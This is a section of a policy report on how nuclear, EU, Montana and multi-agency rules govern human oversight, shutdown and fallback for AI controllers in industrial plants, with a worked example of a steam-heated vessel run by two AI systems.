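Part 53 is the closest alternative already in force. It is open to all types of reactor and introduced the general operator licence that Part 57 would adopt. Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that it makes probabilistic risk assessment, the calculation of how likely different accidents are, central to a plant's safety case. The assessment has to cover effects across several reactor modules, so it is well suited to examining a fault shared by their controllers. The NRC left out of Part 53 some of the flexibility for remote and autonomous operation that Part 57 would allow, although a developer could apply to license the same microreactor under either part. The Breakthrough Institute argues that the NRC should say whether the low consequences or the technology justify the difference.

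An executive order set 23 November 2026 as the deadline for a final Part 57. In October, according to FedScoop, the NRC described a different rule, on reusing government test data, as its first major change to reactor regulations under that order. Part 57 was therefore not final then, and no final version seems to have appeared by late November. Until Part 57 is final, no plant can use its load-following rule.

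### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. If the steam-heated vessel belonged to a district heating plant, its AI could qualify. The AI for the same vessel in a paint factory would not, although a learned trip built into pressure equipment could still be high-risk under a separate rule for regulated products.

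It is harder to say which of the vessel's controllers is a safety component. The Act as adopted in 2024 defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. The subordinate AI meets the second half of this definition, since its failure could overheat the vessel. But the Act's explanatory notes describe safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function, such as water-pressure monitors. An owner could therefore argue that a supervising AI that checks for dangerous commands is a safety component, but that the subordinate AI, which runs the heating, is not. It would be odd for the law to regulate the supervising AI but not the controller it checks.

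Article 14 requires the provider, usually the supplier, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's limits and notice when it malfunctions,
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much,
- disregard, override or reverse its output,
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state.

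The last item applies to the AI system, not the whole plant. Suppose the vessel's two AI systems come from different suppliers and each has its own stop button. Both suppliers might comply, but an operator who pressed only the supervising AI's button would leave the subordinate AI running with its last target. Article 14 doesn't clearly require one stop for both. The Machinery Regulation's rule on stopping related equipment comes closer, but it applies only to machinery.

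Under Article 15, high-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. This wording suits a plant with several controllers. Suppliers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. The article leaves the method open, so it doesn't specifically require a simple fallback controller. Two copies of the same neural network might count as redundancy even though they would make the same mistakes.

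Organisations that use a high-risk system, which the Act calls deployers, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An operator who needs a manager's permission to stop the AI arguably lacks the authority that the Act requires. Deployers must also follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and suspend its use if it presents a serious risk.

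These duties were to begin in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The main argument for the delay was that companies did not yet have the technical standards they would use to show compliance. The argument against it is that plants are already installing AI controllers. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, so an owner who buys an AI controller now may never get these protections from the law. The owner can still write the requirements of Articles 14 and 15 into the purchase contract.

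### The EU Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation takes effect sooner and deals more directly with equipment. It binds manufacturers, and a company that combines several machines into one working assembly generally takes on a manufacturer's duties for the whole, including how the machines behave together.

The regulation has special rules for control systems with "self-evolving" behaviour that can act with some autonomy:

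- The machine must not go beyond its defined task and movement space.
- Safety software of this kind must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times so that it stays safe.

If a machine-learning system with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function, an independent body has to assess it before sale, and the manufacturer's own declaration isn't enough.

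The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a plant controller that keeps learning during operation, but it is less clear whether it covers one whose policy engineers froze after training. A frozen policy can still behave unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions, so operators have good reason to want an independent assessment anyway.

The regulation also sets rules for remotely supervising autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless trucks. The supervisor must receive enough information to see what the machine is doing, and a warning when it needs help. The supervisory function may only allow the supervisor to start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and state. The machine must not operate unless this function is active.

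This last rule closely resembles the timed authorisation proposed for the vessel. However, an active function shows only that the connection works. The supervisor may be asleep, or responsible for thirty trucks when two of them need help at once. The regulation sets no fixed limit on how many machines one person may supervise.

### Montana's dropped shutdown requirement

When introduced in January 2025, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) combined a right to own and use computers with a shutdown requirement for critical infrastructure. The requirement would have created a simple legal duty to be able to take control back from an AI. The legislature removed it before the governor signed the bill on 16 April 2025. The table compares the introduced and enacted versions.

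| | Bill as introduced | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems covered | Any machine-learning system that controls critical infrastructure, wholly or partly | Only those that make a "consequential decision" or are a substantial factor in one |
| Taking control back | The user must be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time | No requirement |
| Running without the AI | A fallback mechanism, with a redundancy and mitigation plan | No specific requirement |
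| Checks | Test the policy and review it every year | No requirement |
| Written policy | Required | Required, but only after deployment |
| Federal plans | Not mentioned | A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough |

The original text required an authority stop and told users to consider the disruption that a full shutdown could cause. Its weakness was the phrase "reasonable amount of time", which it should have tied to the process. For the vessel at full steam with a failed trip, anything over 8.5 minutes from the alarm is too long, while a water company with full towers might have hours.

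As enacted, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) requires a "reasonable" policy that considers a recognised risk management framework. It lists "ISO/IEC 4200" as one such framework, apparently a slip for ISO/IEC 42001. A facility could run under AI control before its policy is written. The Act sets no deadline for writing the policy, names no agency to check it and sets no penalty for failing to have one.

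The Montana Act may not cover a controller like the subordinate AI. The state's definition of critical infrastructure has 22 categories, including power plants, water systems and major industrial manufacturing, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). But the Act never defines a "consequential decision", a term that other AI bills usually apply to decisions about people, such as who gets a loan. It also exempts AI intended for a "narrow procedural task", much like an exception in the EU AI Act, and a company could argue that moving one valve is such a task.

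A less obvious amendment could affect later rules. The Act allows government restrictions on computing only if they serve a compelling interest, and it lists some interests that qualify. The introduced bill listed the ability to shut down an AI's control and return a facility to people, but the enacted version lists only the development of a risk management policy. The list isn't exhaustive, so a city or state agency could still try to require a shutdown capability, but the agency would have to prove that the requirement serves a compelling interest.

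The bill's sponsor, Daniel Zolnikov, argued that most states were regulating AI out of fear and making life unfair for business, though MultiState quotes him on state regulation in general, not on this amendment. A more specific argument for a flexible policy is that facilities differ so much. Returning a power grid to manual control could be more dangerous than leaving the AI running, and small companies may not have the staff to operate manually.

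But the text as introduced largely dealt with this difficulty by letting users weigh the disruption and by requiring a fallback. Its requirement could also be tested, because an inspector can watch operators take the AI off a valve and time them, whereas a policy that only takes a framework into account could describe a stop that nobody has ever tried. The text as introduced was clearly stronger for keeping people in control of a facility.

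Montana was the first state to enact a general right to compute. By April 2025, Arizona had passed a narrower law that stops local governments from restricting computing at a person's home. A proposed constitutional amendment in New Hampshire had made less progress by then. Neither the Arizona law nor the New Hampshire proposal, as MultiState describes them, deals with AI control of infrastructure.

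California's bill SB 1047 would have required developers of very large AI models to be able to shut them down, and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. That objection doesn't apply to Montana's original text, which covered only critical facilities. Montana's text also placed the duty on the company using the AI, which is better for a plant because the developer may not know which valves its model controls.

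A duty to be able to stop an AI is different from a government's power to order it stopped. Under the EU AI Act, national authorities can require companies to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous system, and a recall can include disabling it. Such an order would take days or weeks, which is too slow to protect an overheating vessel, but it could remove a faulty controller from many plants, provided each plant has a fallback that can run without that controller.

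### Guidance from nine agencies

The CISA guidance on AI in industrial control is the broadest of these documents and has no legal force. It is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. Nine agencies published it in December 2025, three from the United States and one each from Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand.

CISA advises keeping a person in the loop for active control. If an AI changes the control logic itself, CISA also recommends adding points at which a person has to step in. A safety threshold, a reading from another sensor or a change in the plant's state could trigger one. On the vessel, for example, a difference of more than 2 °C between two thermometers could freeze the AI's limits until an operator has looked at both.

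The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control, citing unreliability and made-up answers. They also warn that AI may fail to meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure, and that most international AI standards suit office computing better than plant equipment.

The most useful parts of the guidance for a plant with several controllers are probably the thresholds for returning to a non-AI system and the separate AI identity in the logs. On the vessel, each of the two AI systems would need its own identity. But the guidance mostly covers one AI system at a time. It has no rule for when one AI falls below its threshold while another, which depends on its output, still appears healthy, so the plant has to decide whether the second should lose its authority too.

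The document states that following it is voluntary. This allows the agencies to give more specific advice than a law could, and to revise it quickly. But a plant can also ignore all of it without breaking any rule, unless a regulator, insurer or customer requires the plant to follow it.

### Who decides inside the facility

None of these regimes specifies which person controls the list of what each AI may command. CISA states that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. It recommends commitment from senior leaders and clear roles for everyone who builds, runs or maintains an AI system, partly to avoid confusion over liability after an incident. The table gives one workable division of roles for the vessel.

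| Decision | Who should make it | Who should not |
|---|---|---|
| What the authority list contains | The operations manager, as its named owner | The vendor, or a project team judged on steam savings |
| Whether to change the list or retrain an AI | A process-safety engineer, with the owner's signature | The person who asked for the change |
| When to stop the AI | Any operator, alone | Nobody on shift should lack this power |
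| When to give authority back | The shift manager, once someone has found the cause | Any AI system |

The authority list should have one owner because its entries affect each other. If the control engineers own the subordinate AI's permissions and the computer department owns the supervising AI's, each entry may look reasonable on its own while the two together give one system control of both the target and the valve. The owner also needs a deputy for nights and holidays, or urgent changes will be made without approval.

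American chemical plants covered by the federal process safety standard already need a written procedure for changes to technology, equipment and operating procedures. Before a change, the plant has to consider its technical basis, its effect on safety, how long it will last and who must authorise it. If the plant treats new AI permissions and retraining as changes under this procedure, they go through an approval process that staff already know, and someone has to record when any temporary access will end.

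### Stopping without fear of punishment

Operators who have the right to stop an AI may still hesitate because they fear their managers will penalise them. A 1989 European directive on safety at work gives them some protection. Workers who face serious and imminent danger and can't reach their superior must be able to take appropriate steps to avoid it, and their employer may not penalise them for doing so unless they were careless or negligent. American nuclear rules similarly forbid employers to punish workers for raising safety concerns.

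This protection begins much later than the point at which a good policy would have operators stop the AI. By the earlier illustrative calculation, operators should take the valve away from the AI when they think there is roughly a 2% chance that it is failing. At that point the danger is neither certain nor imminent, so the directive might not protect an operator who stops an AI that turns out to be healthy.

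The plant therefore needs a written rule that an authority stop made in good faith will never count against an operator, even if the AI turns out to have been working. Managers should still review each stop to learn what worried the operator, but the review shouldn't go into a personnel file. The plant should also check how it awards bonuses, because if a shift loses its bonus when steam use rises, operators lose money for every stop despite the written rule.

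### Controllers from different vendors

Responsibility is hardest to assign when a failure involves products from different vendors. For example, one vendor might supply the supervising AI and another the subordinate. An update makes the subordinate cut full steam at 97 °C instead of 94 °C, because its new model predicts that residual heat will add only 3 °C. Residual heat still adds 6 °C, so the vessel peaks at 103 °C. The supervising AI doesn't object, because its vendor assumed that the subordinate would always cut the steam at 94 °C. The subordinate's vendor made the original mistake. The supervising AI's vendor can say that nobody mentioned the update, and neither vendor had agreed to test the two products together.

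One party has to be responsible for the combined system, which can be the plant's owner or an integrator, a company hired to make the products work together. It should keep a technical contract for each connection between controllers, like the contracts that coordinate fallbacks. In this case, the contract would include the temperature at which the subordinate cuts full steam. A vendor that wants to change a guaranteed value has to give notice, and the integrator then tests both controllers together before the update goes live.

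CISA advises owners to ask vendors for details of a product's AI features and a way to turn them off. It also advises asking where the models run and whether the product can work on site without a constant connection to the vendor. Vendors should also notify owners if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The owner should add a term requiring all the vendors to accept the arbiter's log, not their own, as the record of who issued each command.

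EU law will divide some of this responsibility by default. Under the AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes an AI's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, takes on the provider's duties. A plant that retrains its supervising AI could therefore become its legal provider without intending to. Suppliers of components for a high-risk system must also agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs. This requirement helps when one vendor builds another's model into its product, but may not when two separate products are connected only through the vessel they both act on.

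The EU's new Product Liability Directive sets separate rules for compensation. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. If defects in two vendors' controllers cause the same injury, the injured person can claim the full amount from either vendor, and the vendors then divide the cost between themselves. The directive doesn't cover damage to property used only for business, so the plant's contracts with its vendors will largely determine who pays for a ruined vessel.
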